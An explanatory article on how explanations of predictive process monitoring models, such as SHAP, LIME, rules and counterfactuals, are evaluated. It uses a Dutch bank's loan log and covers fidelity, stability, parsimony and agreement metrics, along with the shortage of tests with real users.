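# Evaluating AI explanations with the people who carry out a process, not the developers who build the model

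## What is being explained, and who reads it?

Predictive process monitoring uses records of past work to predict how work still under way will turn out. Banks, hospitals, help desks and factories already have such records because their software logs each step staff complete. A machine learning model trained on these records can make a prediction for every current patient, open loan application or repair ticket. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to trace how the input leads to the output, so researchers add methods that explain individual predictions. These explanations are often meant for the staff who handle the work and have to act on what they read.

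In an invented example, a loan officer opens an application and sees that a model predicts a 0.70 chance of cancellation. A short list under the number shows that the average application has a predicted chance of 0.40, and that missing documents add 0.20, repeated offers add 0.15, and the applicant's income subtracts 0.05. The officer has a few minutes to decide whether to call the applicant, make another offer or leave the application alone.

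### Cases, event logs and predictions

A case is one run of a process, here one loan application from submission to decision. An event log holds the recorded steps of many cases. *Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2025), a review of 107 papers, defines an event as an activity with a case number, a start time and an end time, plus any other attributes, such as the worker who did it. The events of one case, in time order, form a trace. While a case is still running, only the beginning of its trace exists, and the model has to predict from that.

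Research in this field often uses a real log of every loan application filed with a Dutch bank in 2016. The bank released the log, and the International Workshop on Business Process Intelligence (2017) ran a contest on it. The log covers 31,509 applications and 1,202,267 events, or about 38 events per application. *Process Mining in the Financial Industry* (Badakhshan, Maciel and Wurm, 2017), a student entry in the contest, describes the usual path. An employee completes the application by phone and makes one or more offers. The bank then waits for a signed offer and papers such as a payslip. If papers are wrong or missing, it marks the application incomplete and calls the customer.

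The bank eventually pays out the loan, denies it or cancels the application. It cancels when the customer never sends the documents or calls to say that the loan is no longer needed, so a cancellation, unlike a denial, is mostly the customer's doing. Blevi, Delporte and Robbrecht (2017), in *Process mining on the loan application process of a Dutch Financial Institute*, the winning professional entry, counted 55% of applications as approved, 33% as cancelled and 12% as denied. Badakhshan and colleagues measured a median of 31 days from the sending of the offers to a cancellation, against 14 days to a payout, so an early warning would leave an officer some time to act.

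Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, divide the work into a training phase, in which a model learns from finished cases, and a prediction phase, in which someone asks it about a case still in progress. The prediction may be an outcome, a number such as the remaining time, or the next step. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) phrases these as an applicant's questions: will the bank accept me, how long will it take, and will I receive an offer? Outcomes are predicted most often. Of the 107 papers in the review by Mehdiyev and colleagues, 65 predict outcomes, 30 the next event and 23 something about time, and some predict more than one.

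Before training, somebody has to turn each trace into a row of features, and an explanation can refer only to those features. For *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Dutch log, using counts of the events in each case up to the return of an offer, along with attributes of the application. The log has no field for income, so they generated one. A count of offers doesn't record their order, so "repeated offers" could mean a customer bargaining hard or an employee correcting a typing error twice.

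### One prediction, three explanations

The list on the loan officer's screen is a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the prediction. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, name SHAP and LIME as the most popular explanation methods in process prediction, and both produce feature attributions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on them and fits a simple model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The simple model's weights are the explanation. SHAP, which is based on an idea from game theory, starts from the average prediction, adds the application's features one at a time, and records how much the prediction changes at each step. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders, or approximates that average when there are too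 many.

The numbers in a SHAP explanation therefore add up. In the example, 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.70. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls this property completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to the model's output for this case minus its average output.

It is tempting to read the 0.20 as the amount by which the prediction would fall if the documents came in. That reading is wrong, and a small calculation shows how wrong it can be. Suppose that one past application in five lacked documents and that one in five, independently, had repeated offers. Suppose also that this applicant's income lowers the prediction by 0.05 whatever the other features are. Here are two possible models, with their predictions before the adjustment for income:

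| Application | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents complete, one offer | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Documents missing, one offer | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Documents complete, repeated offers | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Documents missing, repeated offers | 0.75 | 0.75 |

SHAP gives the same explanation for both models, to two decimal places, and this is the explanation on the officer's screen. When the documents arrive, model A's prediction drops from 0.70 to 0.45, while model B's stays at 0.70 because repeated offers alone are enough to keep it there. The officer cannot tell from the explanation which model the bank is running.

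Bilodeau and colleagues proved a much more general result for numerical features and models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. A user who has only the output of SHAP or a similar method cannot, in general, do better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction. A positive attribution does not show which way the prediction would move, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still be relevant. Linear models are an exception. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again. One such query would distinguish model A from model B.

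That still concerns only the model. Whether getting the documents would save the loan is a question about the applicant. The Dutch bank suspected that customers who face more requests for documents are more likely to turn down the offer. Badakhshan and colleagues found the opposite in the bank's log. Of the applications marked incomplete at some point, 84.3% ended in a loan, compared with 27.75% of the rest. Blevi and colleagues give the likely reason, which is that the bank calls about incomplete files after the customer has decided to take the offer. Customers who lost interest earlier never reached that stage, so their applications lower the success rate of the group never marked incomplete.

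A model trained on this log might well treat a call about missing files as a sign that cancellation is unlikely, the opposite of the invented example. The model could predict well, but an officer who took its attributions as advice would start asking for papers the bank did not need. This mistake is easy to make. Both teams of analysts write of a "positive impact" on the outcome, although they had measured only a pattern.

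*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) points out a further weakness of attributions to single steps. A score for one activity may omit the surrounding steps that give the activity its meaning. For example, a second offer made an hour after the first means something different from one made after two weeks of silence.

A rule explains the same prediction by giving conditions under which the model produces it. In the loan example, the rule is that if documents are missing and the bank has made more than one offer, the model predicts cancellation. An officer can quickly check this against the file, and it shows which features act together, which the attribution leaves out. The rule does not give the weight of each condition or cover applications that don't meet the conditions. For example, if the bank's system flags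 every application at 0.50 or above, the rule holds for this applicant under both model A and model B, but completing the documents removes the flag only under A. Rules often come with a percentage, and the reader needs to know what it measures. "True in 95% of cases" may mean that the model predicts cancellation for 95% of the applications that meet the conditions, which is not evidence that 95% of those customers cancel.

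A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. Under model A, it might read, "If the documents had been complete, the predicted chance would have been 0.45, and the system would not have flagged the application." The attribution could not provide this information. Because counterfactuals are the style closest to advice, readers may be more inclined to mistake them for promises about the customer.

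Under model B, changing only the documents or only the offers would not lift the flag, so the counterfactual has to change both. An officer may conclude that it took both problems to raise the flag, when either would have been enough. Yaacov and colleagues call this over-determination and illustrate it with a road accident that causes both a fatal head injury and a ruptured aorta. They also describe counterfactuals that undo an event but leave its cause in place, such as removing a patient's cardiac arrest but not the organ failure behind it, though they add that newer methods generally avoid this. In the loan process, the equivalent would be to delete the second offer but keep the phone call in which the customer asked for it. The officer also cannot un-send an offer, so only the documents can still change.

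### The people who read it

*XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explanations for automated business processes, lists customers, the staff who carry out the process, managers, business analysts and auditors as possible recipients of an explanation. Developers are not on the list, but they also use explanations. Rizzi and colleagues describe earlier work that traced wrong predictions back to particular features to improve the model. Each reader of the loan explanation has a different decision to make.

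| Reader | Decision |
|---|---|
| Process worker (the loan officer) | Call this applicant, make another offer, or leave the application alone |
| Process analyst | Change the checklist or the order of steps for future applications |
| Manager | Move staff to follow-up calls, or leave the teams as they are |
| Developer | Keep the model, correct its inputs or retrain it |
| Person affected (the applicant) | Send the papers, contest the bank's handling, or go to another lender |

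All of them are stakeholders in the explanation, as are auditors and anyone else with an interest in it. Only the developer's decision is about the model, which is also what an attribution describes. If the 0.20 for missing documents comes from a badly coded field, the developer has learned what the job requires. The other four have to make decisions about an applicant, a team or a procedure, and the explanation gives them only part of what they need.

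### Three kinds of evaluation, and demonstration

The usual way to judge whether the list on the screen is any good starts from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers would handle applications with and without explanations, and the researcher would compare their decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count domain experts doing a shorter or partial version of the task, such as officers judging twenty closed files in an afternoon. Their baseline is how much an explanation from another human helps.

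A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it so that lay people can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or name a change that would alter the output. The last task would expose the problem with models A and B, because a participant who read their identical explanations and answered "complete the documents" would be right about only one model.

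A functionally-grounded evaluation scores explanations on a computable property, such as fidelity (how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does), without asking anyone to read them. Yaacov and colleagues compared their method with SHAP and LIME this way on 22 datasets, measuring computing time and how stable and brief the explanations were. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the property matters, but they allow exceptions when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Yaacov and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept, so the first exception reasonably applies.

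Researchers don't always use these labels as they were originally defined. Mehdiyev and colleagues describe human-grounded evaluation as measuring trust and understanding, and don't mention a simplified task. Chae and colleagues had 179 participants accept or reject loan applications, and chose loans partly because people without special knowledge could follow them. The task comes from a real application, but the experiment is closer to human-grounded by the original definition. Checking who took part and what they had to do is safer than relying on the label. Any test with people who read the explanations is a user evaluation, whatever the task.

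In a demonstration, which belongs to none of the three, a researcher shows the explanation for one or a few selected cases and argues that it looks sensible. No reader performs a task and the researcher computes no measure, so no result could count against the method. A demonstration does prove that the software runs, and it may reveal a gross error. Doshi-Velez and Kim see some merit in the attitude of "you'll know it when you see it", since explanations are for people and should make sense to them. But they object that this approach cannot show which of two sensible-looking methods is better, or whether a method that suits one application will suit another.

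The loan process gives another reason for caution. In the Dutch log, the explanation that fits the data counts requests for missing documents as a sign of success. This looks like a mistake, and a researcher choosing examples for a paper might quietly leave it out. An explanation that counts the requests as a sign of coming cancellation looks more sensible, and it agrees with what the bank suspected before anyone had analysed the log.

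## How often is a demonstration the only test, and why?

Most papers that explain process predictions report no formal test of the explanations. Mehdiyev and colleagues found quantitative or qualitative evaluations in only 18 of the 107 papers they reviewed, and only two used both. Their tables list the other 89, or 83%, as having no evaluation.

Some of those marks are doubtful. The table lists a 2021 paper by Hsieh and colleagues as unevaluated, but in the text of the review, Mehdiyev and colleagues describe its scoring of counterfactual explanations on properties such as the number of features each one changes. The table also lists a 2022 paper by Stevens and colleagues as unevaluated, although its title begins with "Quantifying explainability". It lists a third paper, by Huang and colleagues, the same way, but Chae and colleagues list that paper as evaluated for fidelity. Counting all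 three as evaluated raises the total to 21 of 107, or 20%.

The tables correctly mark a 2024 paper with Rizzi as first author as unevaluated. That paper is *Nirdizati* (2022), which presents a software toolkit and came out in a journal in 2024. It could be confused with a separate paper in which Rizzi and colleagues carried out one of the field's few user evaluations, which the review leaves out. Besides that evaluation, Chae and colleagues found only one earlier than their own, by Galanti and colleagues, and the review does count it.

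The remaining 86 papers are not all demonstrations. Of the 107 papers, 64 use a model that a person can read directly, such as a decision tree. A small tree is its own explanation, so its fidelity is not in doubt, although a loan officer may still be unable to use it. The clearer cases of demonstration alone are among the 59 papers with opaque models, which need a separate explanation method. Even if all 21 evaluated papers belonged to this group, 38 would remain that explain an opaque model without reporting a test the reviewers recognised. Most of these probably show some output and discuss it.

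In *Bringing Light Into the Darkness*, an earlier review of explainable process prediction, Stierle, Brunk and colleagues (2021) already classified techniques by the objective and method of their evaluation. They wrote that researchers had long neglected explainability while deep learning made the predictions more accurate. Evaluation has since become more common, though the numbers are small. In the later review, 3 of the 31 papers from before 2020 are marked as including an evaluation, compared with 15 of the 76 from 2020 onwards, roughly double the share.

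### One in five, or fewer than one in a hundred?

Reviews of explainable AI as a whole give figures that seem to conflict. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that one paper in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. This is the most direct count of demonstrations available. One paper in five included a user study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 0.7% of papers included any human test. Lead author Ashley Suh had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

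| | Nauta and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers counted | 312 that introduce an explanation method | 18,254 with a term such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract |
| Where they came from | Twelve leading computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | Scopus, a broad database of papers and preprints, over about a decade |
| What counted as a test with people | A user study in the paper | A phrase such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and then a human test that the reviewers confirmed by hand |
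| Share that passed | About 20% | 0.7% (128 papers) |

Both figures can be right because they come from different samples. Someone who introduces an explanation method at a leading conference has to argue that it works. The larger sample includes anyone who uses the vocabulary, even scientists who apply an existing method to their own data and have no new explanation to test.

The search terms matter at least as much. Reviewers saw a paper only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The list does not include "user study" or "participants". Chae and colleagues tested explanations on people, but their title and abstract contain none of the required phrases. A paper with a similar abstract would have been counted among the 18,254 but not the 128.

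Suh and colleagues anticipate the objection, noting that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. Their count would have to be almost thirty times too low for the true share to be one in five, so the wider sample probably accounts for part of the gap. Still, 0.7% is best treated as a minimum, and one in five is the better estimate for papers that introduce a method. Smaller reviews also vary a lot. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 23 workshop papers, none of which tested anything on people, and a review of 25 reinforcement learning papers, eight of which did.

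The same study found 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user test, but 109 of them (46%) did not test the explanations with people. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design, and others compared its output with labels that people had written earlier. This figure is harder to explain away than the study's better-known one because the reviewers checked these papers by hand, so the search could not have missed any tests in them.

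Process prediction seems to lag behind the conferences in evaluating explanations. About two-thirds of the papers Nauta and colleagues sampled went beyond showing examples, compared with a fifth of the papers on process prediction. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many of the process papers are mainly about a prediction or an anomaly detector, and the explanation is an extra. But a loan officer who receives such an explanation still has to act on it.

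### Why the tests are missing

Public logs are part of the reason a demonstration may be the only test. Anyone can download the Dutch loan log and train a model on it without having contact with loan officers. Mehdiyev and colleagues point out that benchmark logs suit computed measures but don't give researchers access to people who know the work. The logs may also lack facts that a worker would expect to see in an explanation. Chae and colleagues had to invent each applicant's income, employment status, credit score and age. They set half of the values at random and half by rules, so that the explanations would have some useful features to use.

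Many researchers also have no particular worker in mind. Mehdiyev and colleagues classify 42 of the 107 papers as not specific to any field of application. If a method is meant for every event log, from hospital admissions to paint orders, it is hard to decide which workers should test it.

The absence of workers cannot explain the whole gap, because most of the 107 papers don't report fidelity either, and checking it requires only the log and the model. Mehdiyev and colleagues complain that many researchers treat evaluating explanations as secondary to accuracy. Journals and conferences may well reward this, although the review does not claim this.

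Accuracy also gets more attention because it is easier to measure. The log records how every finished application ended, so a researcher can hide the ending, have the model predict it and count the errors. But the log contains no correct explanations to compare the model's explanations with. Nauta and colleagues attribute the habit of showing reasonable-looking examples to the lack of an agreed way to evaluate explanations.

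Studies with workers are slow and costly. A researcher would have to persuade a bank to release loan officers from their work on loan applications. Suh and colleagues concede that experts are hard to assemble, especially those who did not help build the tool, and some of the studies they counted had only two or three. They answer that the standard datasets for measuring accuracy also took a long time to collect and also contain human biases, and researchers use them anyway.

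Some researchers avoid user studies on principle. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that people favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, so a method that correctly describes a complicated model would score badly in a user study. This is a good argument against asking readers which explanation they like. It is much weaker when readers have to predict what the model will do, because a pleasing but false explanation would lead them to wrong answers. The argument also counts against demonstrations, because the researcher who judges the explanation has expectations too.

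Other researchers think the explanation is obviously clear. Suh and colleagues often encountered the view, stated or implied, that a method must be clear because its output is short or in ordinary language. They reply that even brief texts in a reader's native language can be confusing. For example, "true in 95% of cases" is only five words long but is ambiguous.

The conventions of the field may make it easier for researchers to stop after a demonstration. Some research on business processes follows design science, in which researchers build something, such as a method or a program, to solve a practical problem. In 2007 Ken Peffers and colleagues published a widely used description of this approach with six steps: identify the problem, set objectives for a solution, design and build it, demonstrate it, evaluate it, and communicate the results. Researchers demonstrate the solution by using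 it on at least one instance of the problem. They then evaluate it by measuring how well it works and comparing the result with the objectives, and may go back to improve the design.

Suppose the loan explanation is meant to get officers to call the applicants whom a call could still win over. Producing the list for one application completes the demonstration, but an evaluation would need evidence about the calls. A paper that ends with the list has still gone through most of the steps, and readers can't always tell demonstration from evaluation. Process Excellence Network, a trade outlet, reported on a review of 69 process mining studies that counts demonstrations on industrial cases as one approach to evaluation, alongside metrics and user studies.

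### What one loan application can establish

Hsieh and colleagues, whose counterfactuals are discussed above, published a typical example. They printed the details of a $15,500 loan application next to altered versions that the model predicted would be accepted. A table like this proves that the software runs, lets readers see that the output is short enough to read, and might expose a blunder such as advice to apply for a negative amount.

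A demonstration can mislead because the researcher chooses which applications to show. If a method gave a sensible-looking explanation for one in a hundred applications in the Dutch log and nonsense for the rest, the researcher would still have about 315 sensible-looking examples to choose from. A reader who saw two of them couldn't tell that most of the other explanations were nonsense.

Choosing cases at random removes this problem, but a few cases are still weak evidence. A method that fails on 63% of applications would still give sensible explanations for all three of three random applications about one time in twenty. With twenty random applications, a method that fails on 14% would have the same chance of giving only sensible explanations. It also helps to include cases that the model got wrong. Chae and colleagues did both in their experiment, drawing two correct and two incorrect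 predictions at random, and a demonstration could easily do the same.

This calculation assumes that somebody decided beforehand what would count as a failure, which a demonstration doesn't require. If repeated offers raise the predicted chance of cancellation by 0.15, the researcher can write that hesitant customers ask for more offers. If they lower it by the same amount, the explanation can be that customers stay with a bank that is willing to bargain. Both explanations are reasonable, so neither result could count as evidence against the method.

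An explanation that every loan officer finds sensible may still be false. It is plausible, meaning that it agrees with what people believe about loans, but its fidelity depends only on how accurately it describes the model. Nauta and colleagues collect several warnings against confusing the two. If an explanation looks odd, the model may have learned something odd, or the explanation method may have misdescribed a reasonable model. No one can tell which happened by looking at the output, yet the developer would need to retrain the model in the first case and replace the explanation method in the second.

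The confusion can even make the worse method look better. In the Dutch log, a method that wrongly showed the model using calls about missing papers as a warning sign would seem better to the officer than one that correctly reported what the model had learned.

### The saliency maps that hardly changed

In image recognition, a saliency map highlights the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. If the model recognises a bird and the map traces the bird's outline, people naturally conclude that the model based its answer on the bird.

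In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depended on the trained model at all. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything, and then drew the maps again. They also trained a model on images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a model has learned should change in both checks.

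The maps from some methods changed, but others, including those from a popular method called guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained model. The bird's outline in a map could therefore come from the photograph alone. Nauta and colleagues use this case to argue that visual inspection is not enough, and quote the original warning about confirmation bias in people who take highlighted edges for an explanation.

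Looking at good maps would not have revealed the problem. Finding it took a comparison that the maps could fail, and that comparison required no users. A bank could do something similar by shuffling the outcomes of its past applications, retraining the model and producing the explanations again. If missing documents still added about 0.20 for the same applicant, the explanation would have little to do with what the model had learned about cancellations. Passing this test would be weaker evidence, because an explanation can depend on the model and still describe it wrongly.

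### In defence of demonstrations

Demonstrations are still useful. Suh and colleagues say that sample outputs are important and may serve as circumstantial evidence that a method is explainable, but are not sufficient evidence. A researcher with a new method has good reason to work through one application before asking twenty loan officers to give up an afternoon. If the explanation is a list of sixty features with names like "O_Returned", an activity label in the Dutch log, the researcher can see without a study that it needs more work.

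For some purposes, a study with readers may never be necessary. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists using explanations to discover how something in nature works. Experts can check the proposed principle directly, so it doesn't matter whether the explanation was easy to read. A loan officer with a few minutes per application can't do that kind of checking.

A method's newness is also only a temporary reason for not testing it properly. LIME dates from 2016 and SHAP from 2017. When a recent paper applies one of them to another public log, the new parts are the features, the process and the intended users, and a demonstration provides the least evidence about the users.

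Examples are much better at refuting a claim than at supporting one. Two invented models, A and B, were enough to prove that different models can share a SHAP explanation, but even a hundred attractive explanations could not prove that they never do. A researcher with room for only one example could therefore search the log for the application with the worst explanation and print that.

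## What can be measured without any reader?

A researcher with the log and the model can test an explanation without showing it to anyone. If the explanation lists missing documents first, the researcher can test its fidelity by changing that entry, running the model again and checking whether the prediction changes. Studies of process predictions have also measured stability (whether a method gives the same explanation each time for the same case), parsimony (how few features the explanation uses) and agreement (whether two methods pick out the same features).

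### Fidelity, step by step

Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fidelity of Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, worked out a fidelity test for event logs. For each case, they took these steps:

1. They explained the same prediction ten times, because some methods give a different answer on each run, and kept the top 10% of features that appeared most often.
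2. For each of these features, they found the range of values to which the explanation applied. LIME's output includes such a range, for example that an activity happened more than once but fewer than three times. SHAP's doesn't, so they looked up which values had similar SHAP numbers across the test data.
3. They replaced each of these features with a random value from outside its range and ran the model on the altered case.
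4. They recorded how far the predicted probability had moved, and repeated the alteration ten times.

The score is the average relative change:

fidelity = average of ( |original prediction − new prediction| ÷ original prediction )

Suppose the prediction for the loan application starts at 0.70 and three alterations give 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The prediction changes by 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. Dividing each change by 0.70 gives 0.36, 0.29 and 0.21, which average about 0.29. A higher average is better, because a large change means that the model uses the features at the top of the list.

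The team tested LIME and SHAP on logs of 220 factory cases, 782 hospital cases of sepsis and 4,685 loan applications. They built the models with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They prepared the features in three ways because a summary of a case loses the order of its steps.

| Features | Method | Factory | Hospital | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the case, one model for all | LIME | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
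| | SHAP | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Summary, separate model for each number of completed steps | LIME | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| | SHAP | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Every step in order, separate models | LIME | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| | SHAP | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

SHAP did better in all nine comparisons, by between 0.01 and 0.15. Velmurugan and colleagues call the scores low to moderate, but there is no agreed minimum for an acceptable score. Individual scores also varied a lot around the averages. On the loan log, the scores of individual SHAP explanations were spread almost evenly, with no pattern that an officer could use to decide which ones to believe.

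A score of 0.41 would be easier to interpret if we knew how far the prediction moves when the other features change. *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, by Kseniya Sahatova and colleagues, makes this comparison on the Dutch loan log. For applications with a predicted cancellation, altering the important events moved the prediction by 83% on average, and altering the unimportant ones moved it by 0.5%. For applications with a predicted acceptance, the figures were 91% and 53%. The explanations therefore separated important from unimportant events better for predicted cancellations, even though altering the important events had a larger effect for predicted acceptances.

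Whether an explanation looks better for one model or another can also depend on how many features the researcher changes in the test. The invented models A and B share a SHAP explanation. If the test completes only the documents, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0. If the test also removes the repeated offers, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.80. In *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (2024), a review of 65 papers, Velmurugan and colleagues consider perturbation the most practical way to check whether an explanation has found the features the model uses, but warn that its size and type affect the result.

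The formula also does not account for direction, so an explanation with every plus and minus sign reversed would get the same score. In model B, the repeated offers have a SHAP value of +0.15, but removing only them raises the prediction from 0.70 to 0.76. The test would count this change in the explanation's favour.

### Applications that could not exist

Some of the low scores may be caused by the test itself. A customer cannot return three offers if the bank made only one, but a test that draws a new value for "offers returned" and leaves "offers made" unchanged can create such an application. The training data contains nothing like it, so the model's prediction could change sharply or not at all for reasons unrelated to real applications.

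Velmurugan and colleagues altered the features rather than the log because the model and the explanation methods take the features as input, but they suggest that altering the log might be more appropriate. They also offer two other possible reasons for the low scores: LIME and SHAP may not handle features that depend on each other, and some of the models were inaccurate. On the loan log, fidelity tended to rise as more steps were complete and the model became more accurate, most noticeably for LIME. Fidelity therefore tended to be lower early in the process, when the officer needs the explanation.

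Sahatova and colleagues tried altering whole segments, which are stretches of steps that usually follow one another. For applications with a predicted acceptance, the change in the prediction from altering unimportant parts fell from 53% to 23%. They suggest that altering single events had broken the links between neighbouring steps. However, their replacement values are averages from 100 past applications, and such an average may not be a possible application either.

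A researcher could instead discard every altered case that breaks the rules of the process, or copy in a stretch from a real case. Either method makes some questions impossible to answer. If the bank always calls when documents are missing, no permitted application has one without the other, so the test can't separate their effects.

### Stability

An officer who reopens a file and finds a different reason at the top of the list has good grounds to distrust both. For *Evaluating Stability of Post-hoc Explanations for Business Process Predictions* (2021), Velmurugan and colleagues explained each sampled case ten times and measured how well the ten explanations matched. One measure looks at which features count as most important:

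stability by subset = 1 − (average variance of the features' presence) ÷ [ (k/d) × (1 − k/d) ]

Here d is the number of features, k is the average number that an explanation marks as important, and a feature's presence is 1 if the explanation marks it and 0 if not. Suppose there are ten features and ten explanations, each marking two features. All ten mark missing documents, five also mark repeated offers, and the other five also mark income. The variance is 0.28 each for repeated offers and income and 0 for every other feature, so the average is 0.056. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the stability is 1 − 0.056/0.16, or about 0.65. If all ten explanations marked the same two features, the stability would be 1.

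A second measure uses the weights. It divides the variance of each feature's weight by the absolute value of its mean, averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. The score has no lower limit.

SHAP scored 1.00 on everything, as expected, because the versions tested calculate their numbers from the model without random sampling. The researchers used this result partly to check that their measures worked. LIME samples at random, and its stability by subset for the XGBoost models of the loan process was 0.81 with one summary for all cases, 0.38 with separate models and 0.20 with every step kept in order.

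LIME has more trouble with long cases because each further step adds features. If the data record the activity at each position, every new position needs a column for each activity that could occur there. The loan applications had as few as 11 features near the start and as many as 1,257 by the twentieth step. LIME's random copies of the case are spread thinly over so many features, so two runs can produce quite different simple models. Branching makes this worse because more possible activities mean more columns and fewer past cases for each path. One Dutch municipality's log of building permits, which Sahatova and colleagues also used, has 283 different activities.

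A perfect score can also mean that the explanation is empty. Velmurugan and colleagues noticed sudden peaks in LIME's stability on the loan log and traced them to explanations in which every feature had a weight of zero. Blank explanations are identical, so they count as perfectly stable. Many came from models that were useless or predicted the same outcome for nearly every case, so a blank explanation is fairly informative for a developer. SHAP rarely produced one, even for models that gave the same answer whatever the input.

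Stability also depends on the settings. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020), an earlier version of this work, counted the ten highest-ranked features as important, and LIME scored 0.72 on the factory log with one summary for all cases. The later study counted the features in the top quarter of the range of weights, and LIME scored 0.40. Small changes in the features may explain some of the drop, but the change in cut-off is the most likely cause.

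### Parsimony and agreement

The simplest measure is parsimony, which Stevens and De Smedt (2022) calculate in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction* by counting the features whose weight is not zero. The loan officer's list scores 3, and a lower score means a simpler explanation. On one log of building permits, the SHAP explanation of a random forest (another combination of decision trees) used 342 of 389 features, while a model made of weighted rules used 6. The forest was only slightly more accurate.

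An explanation with 342 numbers is too long to read in a few minutes. The bank could shorten it to the top three, but only by leaving out most of the explanation. The count also depends on how the researchers prepared the data. In the same comparison, a neural network scored 13, partly because it took the activity as a single input, while the other models had 266 separate counts.

A short explanation can still be false. Stevens and De Smedt give the example of a rain forecast explained by "if the grass is green, it will rain". A blank explanation gets a perfect parsimony score of 0.

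To measure agreement, they compare the explanation's ranking of the features with a ranking from a different method, which scrambles one feature at a time across all the cases and records how much the model's error grows. The score is Spearman's rank correlation:

agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ [ n × (n² − 1) ]

where n is the number of features and there are no ties. If the loan explanation ranks documents, offers and income in that order, and scrambling puts offers before documents, the differences are 1, 1 and 0. The score is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. On the same permit log, the rule model scored 0.91, the random forest with SHAP 0.34, and a neural network explained by its attention weights (internal numbers that set how much each input counts) scored −0.07.

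A coarser measure compares how many features of each kind the two top-ten lists contain. If one list has 1 feature about activities, 2 about the case as a whole and 7 about single events, and the other has 2, 2 and 6, the distance between them is √(1² + 0² + 1²) = 1.41. Lower is better, but two lists with no features in common would score a perfect 0 if they had the same number of each kind.

Stevens and De Smedt treat agreement as evidence of fidelity, but the evidence is fairly weak. Scrambling shows what matters to the model's accuracy over many cases, while a SHAP number is a share of one prediction, so the two can differ without either being wrong. Two methods can also agree while making the same mistake. Velmurugan and colleagues make a related point in their 2024 review. They object to using one method as the standard for the rest because, if it were definitive, nobody would need the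 others.

### What the scores leave out

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation. Applied to the loan officer's screen, they divide roughly like this:

| Property | Question about the explanation | What can be computed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does it describe the model truthfully? | Fidelity; agreement is indirect evidence |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Partly, for example whether the numbers add up |
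| Consistency | Does the same application get the same explanation? | Stability over repeated runs |
| Continuity | Do similar applications get similar explanations? | Yes, but ten runs on one application don't test it |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why cancellation and not a payout? | Whether a counterfactual changes the prediction |
| Covariate complexity | Does the officer understand the features? | Very little |
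| Compactness | Is it short? | Parsimony |
| Composition | Are the layout and wording clear? | Very little |
| Confidence | Does it include a probability, and is that accurate? | The accuracy, but not whether the officer understands it |
| Context | Is it relevant to the officer's needs? | Needs a reader |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the officer knows? | Needs a reader, or judgements that people recorded earlier |
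| Controllability | Can the officer adjust it usefully? | Needs a reader |

The computed measures are best at assessing the content of an explanation and worst at assessing whether it helps the person who has to use it. An explanation can easily score well without helping that person. Suppose a model predicts a 0.70 chance of cancellation because the customer applied 26 days ago, wants the loan for a car and applied in December. Altering these three features lowers the prediction to 0.30, so fidelity is 0.57, higher than any LIME or SHAP result in the table. The explanation is also the same on every run, has only three features and matches the ranking from scrambling. But the officer cannot change the date or the car, and learns nothing about whether to call or make another offer. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that faithfulness and stability do not guarantee that anyone can act on an explanation.

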